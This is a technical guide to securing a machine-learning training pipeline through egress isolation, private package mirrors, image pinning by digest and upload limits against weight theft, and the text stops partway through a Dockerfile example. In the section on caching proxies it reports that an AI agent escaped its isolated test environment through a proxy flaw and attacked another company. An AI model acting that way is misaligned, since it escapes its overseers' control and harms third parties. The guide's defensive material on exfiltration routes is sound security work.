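# Securing machine-learning training pipelines with network isolation, pinned container images and dependency scanning

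## What a training pipeline runs and what can go wrong

A training pipeline builds a software environment, runs a training job inside it, and saves the resulting machine-learning model as a set of weights, the numbers the model learned from data. Volunteers and companies outside the organisation write most of the pipeline's code and publish it on the internet. That code runs alongside the training data, the weights and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that give access to other systems.

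Three controls reduce the risk. Network isolation blocks traffic between the training machines and the internet, except on permitted routes. Pinned container images fix the exact contents of the software environment. Dependency scanning uses tools such as pip-audit and Safety to check the Python packages in that environment against lists of known flaws.

One example shows where each of them matters. A company wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, on several years of its own customer-support conversations. It uses PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks. The run takes nine days on eight machines, or nodes, each with eight GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic).

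### Building the image

The team starts with a container image, a packaged file system with settings from which any number of identical containers can start. A container is an isolated process that can access only the files in its image and whatever the operator adds. According to Docker's *What is an image?*, images consist of layers, each a set of file changes, and nobody can alter an image once it exists, only add new layers on top. The team therefore adds its own layers to a base image that somebody else made.

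*Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker* (Openja, Majidi and colleagues, 2022) examined 406 open-source projects and found that most base images supplied an operating system, GPU software, a language such as Python or a whole machine-learning framework. The example starts from NVIDIA's PyTorch image. Release 26.02 contains CUDA 13.1.1, the software that lets programs use NVIDIA's GPUs, and an early build of PyTorch 2.11.

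The base image comes from a registry, a server that stores and distributes images. A pipeline can request the image by tag, a readable label such as "latest", or by digest. The digest is a hash, a short string computed from the image's contents, and changing one byte of the image gives a different string. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when a publisher uploads a new image under a tag already in use, the registry normally moves the tag from the old image to the new one. The old image stays available under its digest.

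At this step, a build machine runs code from NVIDIA, the operating system's suppliers and the team itself. The machine needs no customer conversations and should hold none. It does hold a login for the registry and a token for the company's private source code, and such secrets tend to end up in the image. Docker's *Building best practices* shows with a four-line build file that an environment variable set in one step stays readable in that step's layer even if a later step unsets it.

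### Installing packages

Next the build file calls pip, Python's standard installer, to add the packages the base image lacks. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a package as a versioned archive file that distributes one release of a project. pip fetches packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index, where any Python developer can publish. The team may name a dozen packages, but those depend on others, which have dependencies of their own. pip installs all of these transitive dependencies too, though few people on the team could say who wrote them.

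PyPI offers packages in two formats. A wheel contains exactly the files that pip copies into place. A source distribution contains raw source code, which pip must first build into a wheel by running a build program that the source distribution specifies. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* says that pip does this whenever it finds no suitable wheel. Installing a package can therefore run a stranger's code before anyone uses the package.

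The team can tell pip to refuse source distributions. That closes one opening, but the code in a wheel still runs once the training script imports the package, that is, loads it for use. Sometimes it runs sooner. Python looks for files ending in .pth each time it starts and executes import lines that it finds there, so a package that installs such a file gets to run even in programs that never import it, a trick that Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* describes. (Confusingly, PyTorch users often give the same ending to files of model weights, which have nothing to do with it.)

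By default, pip checks each download against a hash from the same server as the file, which catches damaged downloads but not tampering by someone who controls the server. To protect against that, a team has to keep its own list of versions and hashes, as pip's *Secure installs* explains. Many users don't even fix the version. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026 estimates that 40 to 50% of installs of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting to AI models, took the newest release.

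All this third-party code can read the data on the build machine. It can also write to the image and so reach the eight nodes, which hold more data.

### Launching, training and saving

A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, now starts a container on each node. The team gives the containers a key for reading the conversations from cloud storage, another for writing results, and a login for a dashboard that plots progress. Python doesn't isolate packages in the same process from each other, so a small library for drawing progress bars can read all three credentials.

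Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, describes a malicious package that, from this position, collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and logins for cloud providers, Docker and Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. On cloud machines, it also queried the metadata service, an internal address that gives each machine the credentials for its assigned role. Malicious code in a container may therefore be able to get credentials even if the team passed no keys into it.

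When training starts, the script loads the original weights, reads the conversations in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Every few hours it writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from which it can resume. From here on, the company's script, PyTorch, the GPU libraries and all the transitive dependencies run in the same process, which holds the complete dataset and the model.

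The checkpoints go to cloud storage and need as much protection as the conversations. PyTorch's *Security Policy* notes that training data can sometimes be recovered from a model's weights, especially if the model overfits. Anyone who copies the final checkpoint gets the finished model and possibly some of the customers' words.

### What sets training apart from a web service

Most advice on securing software is written for web services. A training job is easier to protect in one respect, because it doesn't need to accept requests from unknown users and the team knows in advance which data it will read. Other differences make training jobs harder to protect than web services.

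A training pipeline's packages are large and mostly compiled. The compiled parts of a wheel are machine code without the source, so a reviewer cannot simply read what they do. Openja and colleagues found that a small number of files took up much of the space in machine-learning container images. Size affects security because people avoid rebuilding and rescanning what takes a long time to download. The builds are also hosted in different places. For release 2.12, PyTorch publishes the standard GPU build on PyPI, while owners of older GPUs must go to PyTorch's own server (*Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*). A team that copies approved packages to an internal server may have to copy from both.

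The container image includes the CUDA libraries, but the GPU driver is on the host machine, and all containers on that machine share it. The driver and library versions have to match, a requirement included in PyTorch's instructions for compiling it from source. Pinning the image by digest does not pin the driver version, and a scan of Python packages does not cover the driver.

The 64 GPUs must constantly exchange results over the links between nodes. To keep this fast, PyTorch's developers left out encryption and any check on who is connecting. According to PyTorch's security policy, anyone with access to the network can run code with the rights of the user who started the job, so an intruder on one node can probably take over the other seven. PyTorchKR's *PyTorch 2.14 출시* (2026), a Korean community summary, describes a newer feature that lets one process read and write another's memory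 without the other taking part. The policy cited here shipped with version 2.6.0. Version 2.15 has since made a rewritten communication layer the default (PyTorch, 2026), so a team using it should check the current policy and treat the links as unprotected until it has done so.

A node may well fail during a nine-day run. According to PyTorchKR, the standard recovery until PyTorch 2.14 was to stop the whole group of processes and restart it. If the launch script specifies its image by tag, a replacement node on day six may pull a different image from the one the other seven nodes have been running since day one.

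Model weight files are the oddest item for anyone used to web services, because they look like data but can run code when loaded. PyTorch's traditional format stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call other code. PyTorch's security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs". It recommends safetensors, a more restricted format, for the most safety, and calls PyTorch's weights-only loading mode "secure to our knowledge". It says never to load an untrusted file without that mode. A training job that restarts loads weight files at least twice, once for the original model from outside and once for its own checkpoint from storage. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint store may therefore be able to choose what code the job runs when it restarts.

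### Four threats

Weights-only loading has had known vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that have an advisory, a published record of which versions of a package are affected. OSV is a public database of advisories, and its *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) covers PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, in which a crafted file could run commands even in weights-only mode. Version 2.6.0 fixed that flaw. In January 2026 another advisory, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), described crafted files that corrupt memory in the same mode. The remedy for such flaws is to upgrade promptly.

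A malicious release is a package version published with deliberately harmful code. It has no advisory when it first appears because nobody has noticed the code yet, so the sensible policy is to wait some days before installing a new version. But waiting also delays fixes for accidental flaws, and much of the argument about pinning is about how a team should balance the two risks.

An image tag can be moved to different contents without any change to the team's build file. This is usually harmless, since publishers move tags to deliver security fixes, but an attacker who has stolen the publisher's login can move them too. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reports that on 21 October the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to a credential-stealing build for about two and a half hours. PyPI is stricter than most registries. It does not let the files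 of a published version change, as pip's documentation notes, so an exact version number on PyPI is more reliable than a tag.

The fourth threat is theft of data or weights over the network. Attacks by the other routes often end this way, but theft can also begin with a stolen password or a dishonest employee and involve no bad package. In every case, the conversations or checkpoints have to leave the machine or cluster as outbound network traffic, called egress.

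### The threats against the controls

| Threat | Network isolation | Pinned images | Dependency scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability in a dependency | Limits: outsiders cannot reach the flaw directly | Does nothing: the flawed version stays in place | Detects, if there is an advisory |
| Malicious release | Limits: the code may run but has few places to send what it finds | Limits: protects images built before the release | Detects, once there is an advisory |
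| Image tag moved to other contents | Limits: a bad image can start but has few ways out | Prevents | Does nothing about the move |
| Theft of data or weights over the network | Prevents, except over permitted routes | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. Pinning an image gets only "limits" against malicious releases because a digest preserves whatever went into the image, so a team that built during those hours in October would have pinned the malware. Pinning can also increase exposure to known vulnerabilities, since the team no longer receives the fixes that a moving tag would have brought. The "prevents" in the bottom row depends on the list of permitted routes, which must include at least the checkpoint store. Isolation from the internet also does not close the open links inside the cluster.

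Evidence on how well the controls work comes in several kinds. Documentation describes what a control guarantees when it is configured correctly, which it often isn't. Accuracy tests run scanners on packages with known flaws and count the misses and false alarms, but the results apply less well to a team's own packages. Measurements of real images and package trees can show how common vulnerable versions are, though a flaw may be in code that no job calls. In simulations, researchers replay past releases under a different rule, such as a week's delay before each update. This lets them compare policies that few organisations have tried, but it assumes that attackers would have acted the same way. Only incident reports show what real attackers did, but victims write many of them in a hurry, and attacks that a control stopped are seldom reported. LiteLLM's October case shows how much the first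 account can change. On 22 October Markovic reported that the company suspected a recently patched vulnerability. A day later Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the break-in to a master key that had been in a public repository in May and that nobody had revoked.

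## What network isolation guarantees and what it leaves open

By default, most networks let a machine connect to any address on the internet. Default-deny egress blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations on an approved list. In the fine-tuning job, a malicious progress-bar library could still read the customer conversations, but it could not send them directly to its author's server.

### Closing the routes one by one

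A team usually starts by putting the training nodes in a private subnet, a range of internal addresses with its own route table, which determines where traffic for each destination goes next. If the table has no route to the internet, the network drops packets addressed there, regardless of what software is running on the node.

Many private subnets can still reach the internet through a NAT gateway, a device that lets machines without public addresses open outbound connections. Outsiders cannot connect in through the gateway, but stolen data can leave through it. Removing public addresses also does not by itself control outbound traffic. According to Microsoft's *Secure an Azure Machine Learning training environment with virtual networks*, training machines without a public address no longer need inbound internet traffic, but the team has to configure outbound access separately.

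Firewall rules restrict what the nodes can reach inside the network. On AWS, these rules belong to security groups, and a training job needs a group that lets its nodes connect to each other. If a job needs some internet access, a firewall can also inspect its outbound traffic. Microsoft's *Configure inbound and outbound network traffic* describes a route that sends traffic for 0.0.0.0/0 (every address) to the firewall's private address.

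By now the job is so well isolated that it cannot read its own training data, because cloud storage normally has public addresses. A private endpoint solves this by giving the storage service an entrance inside the team's network. AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* explains how to set one up for S3, Amazon's storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. (A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a customer's own network within AWS.)

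A full air gap removes even these routes, because no cable or radio link connects the machines to any outside network and people carry data in and out on disks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states. Inside that network, the machines that hold model weights sit in "weight enclaves" behind a second boundary. A team that rents ordinary cloud machines cannot have an air gap, because it starts and stops those machines over the internet.

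### What each platform blocks

Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning are cloud services that run training jobs on rented machines. SageMaker's network isolation setting cuts the container itself off from the network. It is easy to confuse with SageMaker's private-network mode, which connects the container to the team's virtual private cloud (VPC), where the team's own routes and rules apply. Azure's managed virtual network is one that Microsoft sets up around a team's workspace. On Kubernetes, a team writes its own NetworkPolicy rules, which apply to pods, the groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together.

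The table draws on two AWS pages, *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* and the one on VPC access, as well as Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* and Kubernetes' *Network Policies*.

| Setting | What it blocks | Who moves the data | Cloud credentials in the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker network isolation | All outbound calls, even to S3, except between nodes of the same job | SageMaker, from outside the container | None |
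| SageMaker private-network mode | Whatever the team's routes, security groups and endpoint policies do not allow | SageMaker, and the job itself if its code calls S3 | Yes, for the job's role |
| Azure managed network, approved outbound only | Everything except private endpoints, certain Microsoft services and rules the team adds | The training machine, over a private endpoint | Available if the team gives the machine an identity |
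| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | TCP, UDP and SCTP connections that no rule allows | The job itself | Whatever the team or the cluster supplies |

SageMaker's network isolation comes closest to a guarantee, and one parameter, `EnableNetworkIsolation`, turns it on. By default, SageMaker containers have internet access, and AWS warns that a library installed by accident could send the data to a remote host. With isolation on, the container has no network access. SageMaker copies the data in from S3 and the results back out, using a role whose credentials never enter the container. If a team also uses a VPC, these transfers pass through the VPC, but the container still cannot reach anything in it.

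The main drawback is that the job cannot report to a tracking server, even one that the company runs itself, or install a forgotten package at startup. Two of Amazon's ready-made containers, for Chainer and for reinforcement learning, don't support network isolation because they need direct access to S3. Malicious code can also still write a customer's details into the log or the model files, which SageMaker then copies out of the container. An attacker would need access to those copies to collect anything, and getting it is much harder than running a server on the internet.

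Azure's managed network blocks outbound traffic by default only in its "allow only approved outbound" mode. The other mode allows all internet traffic. In the approved-only mode, Azure creates private endpoints for the workspace and its storage, key vault and image registry. It also opens routes to seven groups of Microsoft services, including the directory service that issues access tokens. The team can add destinations by host name, but Microsoft does not guarantee protection against data theft through them.

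A rule that permits a host name permits access to every account on that host. For example, Microsoft's list of hosts for downloading Hugging Face models includes every host under docker.io, which belongs to the public registry Docker Hub. The job only needs to pull images from there, but anyone with an account can also upload them. Malicious code containing its author's login could pack the conversations into an image and push it to the author's account.

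Kubernetes gives the least protection by default, since a pod that no policy selects can connect anywhere. The following policy would isolate the example job by allowing all pods in the "training" namespace (a named section of the cluster) to connect only to each other and to a private storage endpoint.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: finetune-egress
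  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}            # every pod in this namespace
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector: {}        # the job's other nodes
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.20.0.0/28   # private storage endpoint
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

Kubernetes stores a network policy but relies on a network plugin to enforce it. If the cluster's plugin doesn't support policies, the policy has no effect, and nothing warns the team. Policies can only add permissions, so if a colleague creates a second policy allowing all egress for the same pods, the first no longer restricts their outbound traffic. As of version 1.36, rules can't explicitly deny a destination. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and connections that are already open may survive the change. To guard against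 these problems, the team can have a throwaway pod in the same namespace try to reach an outside address, and launch the real job only if the attempt fails.

### Serving the job without the internet

Nearly everything the example job would fetch from the internet can come from inside.

| Flow | Usual source or destination | Without internet |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | PyPI, PyTorch's own server | The build machine installs them from an internal mirror; the training nodes install nothing |
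| Container image | NVIDIA's public registry | The team copies the base image into a private registry and builds on it there |
| Original weights and conversations | A model-sharing site, cloud storage | The team puts both in its own storage beforehand; the job reads them over a private endpoint, or the platform copies them in |
| Checkpoints | Cloud storage | The same endpoint, with permission to write to one bucket only |
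| Logs | A logging service | The cloud provider's log service, over a private endpoint or through the platform |
| Experiment tracking | A hosted dashboard | A tracking server inside the network, or figures printed to the log |
| Traffic between nodes | The other seven nodes | The cluster's own network, with a rule that admits only this job's nodes |

Experiment tracking tends to cause the most argument, because researchers like hosted dashboards and check them from home. A hosted dashboard needs an outbound route to a server that thousands of other customers also use, so it has the same weakness as docker.io. Running a tracking server internally removes that route but requires some maintenance.

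On AWS, the registry needs two endpoints, and the log service and the service that issues temporary credentials need one each. A study guide by MindMesh Academy puts the cost of five such endpoints, each in two of Amazon's data-centre zones, at about $73 a month. The gateway endpoint for S3 is free. These costs are negligible compared with the price of 64 GPUs for nine days.

Image building is harder to isolate than training. When Azure's image registry is behind a private network, it can no longer build images, so the team has to assign the work to another machine. Microsoft notes that this machine must be able to reach the package repositories. The team can open a route to public repositories or supply packages privately.

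### Frozen mirrors and caching proxies

The two ways to supply packages privately differ a good deal in what they protect against. One is a frozen mirror, which holds only copies that somebody has approved. It needs no route to the internet, because a person or a separate machine brings new files to it. A malicious release that appears on PyPI in the morning stays out of that afternoon's build unless somebody approves it in between. Researchers who want a new library have to request it and all its transitive dependencies, then wait for approval.

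A caching proxy downloads a package from the internet the first time someone requests it, without requiring approval, and keeps a copy for later requests. If the build file specifies the newest version, the proxy will deliver a malicious release just as PyPI would, and it may keep serving the file after PyPI has removed it.

The proxy also connects to both sides of the boundary. It receives requests from machines without internet access and connects to the internet on their behalf, so anyone who takes it over from inside has a way out. This happened in July 2026, when one of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from its isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reported that the agent had found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities, which JFrog (2026)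 says it resolved with OpenAI's team.

A team that keeps a caching proxy should treat it as an exposed server, install its security updates within days and put it on its own subnet. The team should also limit the proxy's outbound connections to the few package hosts it needs, which restricts where an attacker who controls the proxy can connect. Only build machines need access to the proxy, so training nodes should have none.

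The example company should probably use both a caching proxy and a frozen mirror. Developers use the proxy on machines without customer data, and builds for the training cluster install from the mirror. A package moves from the proxy to the mirror once somebody has approved it.

### Gaps in the configuration

Name resolution is the gap that teams most often leave open, because blocking it breaks programs that rely on a resolver to translate server names into addresses. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a policy that denies all egress also blocks these lookups, so jobs that need them require an extra rule. Many teams add the rule and stop there. But an internal resolver usually forwards any name it can't resolve to the internet server responsible for that name, and an attacker can run that server. Malicious code can then send out stolen data by including it in the names it looks up.

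A domain name can have about 250 characters, of which an attacker might fill 200 with data at 5 bits each, or 125 bytes per lookup. At that rate, a 2 kB credential takes 16 lookups. A 140 GB checkpoint would take more than a billion, enough that someone should notice. The standard fix is a resolver that answers only for listed names and forwards nothing else. A job that needs just one or two servers can do without a resolver if the team writes the servers' addresses into the container's hosts file, which is why the policy above has no rule for name resolution. On AWS, a team has to restrict lookups in the resolver itself, because security groups don't filter traffic to Amazon's resolver.

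Storage permissions are often too broad. The default policy on AWS's private endpoint for S3 allows any user or service in the VPC full access to S3, including buckets that belong to other customers. Malicious code that carries its author's keys can therefore copy the conversations to its author's bucket without using the internet. A custom endpoint policy that allows access only to the company's own buckets prevents this.

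AWS also recommends a policy on the buckets themselves that accepts only requests from the VPC. A team needs both policies, because this one stops an attacker who has stolen the job's storage key from using it outside the VPC. The default policy also lets a container without internet access install packages from Amazon's Linux repositories, which are stored in S3. AWS supplies a rule that blocks this.

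Azure has a similar problem with service tags, which are names for the address ranges of a whole Microsoft service. A rule for a tag allows traffic to every address in those ranges, including ones the job never uses. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* advises replacing the tag for Azure's content-delivery service with two specific host names.

The metadata service, which supplies a cloud machine's role credentials, is usually at 169.254.169.254. Requests to it never leave the cloud provider's machine, so removing the internet route does not block them, and AWS's security groups do not filter them. SageMaker's network isolation keeps the credentials out of the container, but elsewhere the team has to do this itself. On AWS, it can require the newer version of the service, which uses a session token, and limit the reply to one network hop, so that the reply reaches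 the machine but expires before it gets to a container with its own network address. The machine's role should also have very few rights, because a later change to the cluster can reverse these settings.

Shared services are a risk because jobs that cannot reach each other can often reach the same log collector, tracking server or resolver. If one of these has internet access, it can carry data out in the same way as a package proxy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its July incident, the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls so that taking over one supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. This is a good rule for smaller organisations too, and they can easily check it by listing the services a training node can reach and where each one can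 connect.

In Kubernetes, a NetworkPolicy cannot stop a pod from connecting to the node it runs on, so a training job can use any agent that listens there without requiring a password. Kubernetes also places a token for its API in each pod unless the team turns this off, although training jobs rarely need one.

Most network plugins do not apply NetworkPolicy to pods that use the host's network directly, because they cannot tell such a pod's traffic from the node's own. Distributed training jobs often use this setting, called `hostNetwork`, to reach the fast network cards. Alauda's *Network Security Policy* contains a rule that rejects any pod with this setting, written for Kyverno, a tool that checks new pods before the cluster admits them.

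If the training software needs the setting, the limits have to be set in the subnet's routes and the node's firewall instead. The separate high-speed network that many clusters use for GPU traffic, such as InfiniBand, also needs limits outside Kubernetes network policy, because plugins normally filter only a pod's main interface and Kubernetes only guarantees that a deny-all policy stops TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic. The usual protection is to connect the fast network only to the training nodes and divide it between jobs at the switches.

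### What a bandwidth limit protects

Since some routes always stay open, a team can also limit how much data passes through them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits (2026)* observes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that this suits AI models in particular because model weights are very large files, while most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small.

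A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has a 140 GB checkpoint, or 1.12 trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying it out takes 112 seconds.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 13 days | 162 days |
| The same weights cut to 4 bits each | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 3.2 days | 41 days |
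| Customer conversations, compressed | 1 GB | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 28 hours |
| One credential | 2 kB | 1.6 microseconds | 0.016 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

At 10 kB/s, a thief can send out 7.8 GB during the nine-day run, about an eighteenth of the checkpoint. The second row covers a thief who compresses the weights first, at some loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft (2026)* studies that kind of attack and lists strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

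The example company has a further problem because it started from an existing model instead of training a new one. If the original model is public, a thief needs only the difference between the original and the fine-tuned weights. Many teams fine-tune by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. A 500 MB adapter would take 14 hours to send out at 10 kB/s, well within the length of the training run.

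A rate limit protects a large checkpoint quite well and a big dataset to some extent. It barely protects an adapter or a compressed text archive, and it doesn't protect a password, an access key or a single customer's conversation at all. It doesn't protect know-how either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the techniques behind an AI system can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

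Leaking the key in the table's bottom row can also expose the checkpoint in the top row. Malicious code can send out the key to the checkpoint store in a fifth of a second. If the store accepts that key from anywhere, the attacker can then download the checkpoint from outside at full speed, bypassing the training cluster's bandwidth limit. The limit therefore depends on the bucket policy that accepts requests only from the VPC.

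The bandwidth limit belongs on the outer boundary, with the nodes and the checkpoint store together inside it. A job that saves 140 GB every few hours cannot work if its checkpoints have to cross a 1 Mbit/s limit, since saving one checkpoint would take longer than the run. The limit needs to apply only to outbound traffic, so incoming packages and data can arrive at full speed.

Upload limits suit training jobs better than public chatbots. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes that a company serving a model cannot set the limit below the volume of text it has to send its customers. A training job has no customers, and its logs and progress figures are small. For the harder case of serving, Redwood Research estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent anyone from stealing the weights without physical access to the data centre, and about a 60% chance that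 they would be a useful line of defence. The post suggests training in a separate data centre with even stricter limits, then carrying the finished weights to the serving one. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)*, Anthropic already uses egress limits.

Either software or hardware can enforce the limit. *SNAS (2026)* describes the software method that the data company Snowflake uses for its customers' code. A small program in the operating system's kernel looks up the permitted rate for each packet, uses the packet's size to calculate when it may leave, and stamps it with that time. The kernel holds the packet until then. An administrator can set different rates for different policies. But an attacker who takes over the host's kernel can switch off this software limit, while a limit set by a slow cable would remain in place.

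### How RAND's security levels treat isolation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the best-known scheme for deciding how much isolation a model needs. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, from amateurs (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5).

At SL1 and SL2, RAND asks for good general practice, such as commercial firewalls, encryption and keeping the weights on servers rather than laptops, but does not require isolation. Limits on output begin at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. At that level, people who work with the weights must do so in one of three ways. They can use narrow, reviewed functions that never reveal the weights. They can run any code on a machine whose total output is capped, for example at 1% of the weights' size per year. Or they can work freely on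 a network with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring storage devices in or out.

Ordinary fine-tuning code has full access to the weights, so the example job would need the capped machine or the isolated room. RAND advises setting the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because weights can be compressed and part of a model may be useful on its own. For a 140 GB checkpoint, an annual cap of 1% of that reduced size is 140 MB, or about 4 bytes per second. At that rate, a 2 kB credential would still get out in under eight minutes.

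At SL4, which concerns the standard operations of leading state hackers, hardware has to enforce the limit across all continuous connections combined. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year but says the threshold needs more research. At SL5, all weights except those in production use sit in a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted requirements that they hope laboratories can meet by 2028 or 2029. Their draft relies on the same arithmetic as the table above, which they say requires the model to be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Anything above the limit travels on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

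The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The burden depends on the job, which helps explain the disagreement. A limit of a few bytes per second is tolerable for a nine-day batch job that produces one file, but it's a serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to spend an afternoon examining a model's internals.

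RAND's levels also cover only the weights, not training data. For the example company, the conversations are probably the greater worry, because the law protects its customers and a thief can read text without a GPU. Such a company gains more from a strict list of allowed destinations than from a bandwidth cap.

### What isolation costs

Network isolation slows debugging. When a job fails on an isolated node, the engineer cannot install a tool to investigate or paste the error into an online service from that machine. Blocked connections are also confusing, because they often look like ordinary timeouts and Kubernetes cannot log what a NetworkPolicy has blocked. Teams usually put debugging tools into the image beforehand, which makes the image larger and gives an intruder the same tools.

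Somebody has to download anything from outside, such as the original weights or a new package, on a connected machine, check it, and copy it across. The package scanner's advisory data has to come in the same way. Setting up the network also takes time. On Azure, the first machine in a managed network can take around 30 minutes to start, and the first rule for a host name adds about 10 more minutes and a charge for a firewall. Enabling the managed network on an existing workspace requires deleting and recreating all its computing machines, and the network can't be turned off afterwards.

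These sums are small compared with what a large laboratory pays. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tightening its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of its workloads were still paused then. It was moving a large, running research programme behind new boundaries. A company that isolates its first training cluster before anyone depends on it should find this much easier.

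Isolation's most direct drawback for security is that patches arrive late. RAND expects production systems to install security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. A frozen mirror refreshed once a month will miss both deadlines, and the teams with the strictest isolation may end up running the oldest software. Isolation does not help if the code that loads weight files has an old flaw and a crafted file comes in through the approved route. A mirror therefore needs a faster process for security fixes, with a named person who can approve them the same day.

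## What a pinned image proves and what it does not

An isolated cluster still runs whatever image the team brings into it. Pinning the image by digest ensures that its bytes are the ones the team chose, and any machine can check this without trusting the registry. The digest doesn't guarantee anything else about the image, though people often assume it does.

### From one changed byte to a new digest

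A registry stores an image as several files. Each layer is a compressed archive, and a configuration file holds settings such as environment variables and the start command. A text file called the manifest lists the hash and size of each of these files. The image's digest is the SHA-256 hash of the manifest.

OCI Playground's *OCI Image Spec* reproduces the image standard from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body. Under the standard, a tool should first compare a file's size with the expected size. It then computes the file's SHA-256 hash, writes it as 64 hexadecimal digits after "sha256:", and compares the result with the expected digest. The tool checks the manifest this way, then each file the manifest lists.

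Suppose a toy image has one layer, which contains only the text "hello world". (Real layers are archives, but the check is the same.) Its manifest would include these lines:

```json
"config": { "size": 7023, "digest": "sha256:5b0b…1270" },
"layers": [
  { "size": 11, "digest": "sha256:b94d…cde9" }
]
```

Someone now changes the first letter to a capital. CiphersOnline's *SHA-256 Hash Generator* gives the hashes of both versions.

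| Layer's contents | Size | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| hello world | 11 bytes | b94d27b9934d3e08a52e52d7da7dabfac484efe37a5380ee9088f7ace2efcde9 |
| Hello world | 11 bytes | 64ec88ca00b268e5ba1a35678a1b5316d212f4f366b2477232534a8aeca37f3c |

If an attacker swaps a layer but leaves the manifest alone, the new layer doesn't match the hash listed in the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest, its hash no longer matches the digest in the team's build file. The download fails either way. To get past the check, the attacker would need a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, which the scheme assumes nobody can find.

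Vulners' *Medium*, an advisory for Docker, describes a flaw in the OCI standards that let tools interpret a single file in two ways, so two machines could check the same digest and still run different content. The current standard recommends that each manifest include a field specifying its type.

### Tags and multi-platform images

When a tool pulls an image by tag, it uses whatever manifest the registry returns for that tag. It checks each layer against the manifest but has nothing to check the manifest itself against. Like pip's default check, the layer check catches a damaged download but not a substituted image.

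A tag that looks like a version number can be reassigned to a different image too. For this reason, Flower's *Pin a Docker Image to a Specific Version*, written for users of its machine-learning framework, tells anyone who wants a fixed image to specify the digest.

One tag often covers several processor types. It then points to an index, a file that lists the digest of one manifest for each type. Docker's *Image digests* gives an example for a Python image:

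| What the digest identifies | Digest |
|---|---|
| The index, covering all platforms | sha256:6e05…d231 |
| The image for Intel and AMD processors (amd64) | sha256:94a0…ea1a |
| The image for ARM processors (arm64) | sha256:7f1d…bc43 |

Pinning the index by its digest fixes both images, because the index contains their digests. This suits a team with ARM laptops and Intel servers. Pinning the amd64 image alone is just as strict but works only on amd64 machines.

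Docker's scanning service evaluates each platform's image by its own digest, so a scan report may list 94a0 while the build file names 6e05, which can confuse anyone comparing the two records. Images for different platforms also contain separately compiled programs, so a clean report on one doesn't mean another is clean.

Copying an image to a private registry, as the example team does, can also change its digest. iximiuz Labs' *How Container Images Actually Work* notes that the same image may have different digests in two registries while its image ID, a hash of the configuration, stays the same. The configuration lists hashes of the uncompressed layers and the manifest lists hashes of the compressed ones, so a tool that recompresses the layers produces a new manifest. Pulling an image to a laptop and pushing it from there may also drop the image's versions for other platforms. The team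 should use a tool that copies manifests unchanged, such as crane or Skopeo, and compare the digests afterwards.

### What a pinned base image covers

In a Dockerfile, Docker's build file, the `FROM` line names the base image. The example team could write it in two ways:

```dockerfile
# by tag
FROM nvcr.io/nvidia/pytorch:26.02-py3

# by tag and digest
FROM nvcr.io/nvidia/pytorch:26.02-py3@sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
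```

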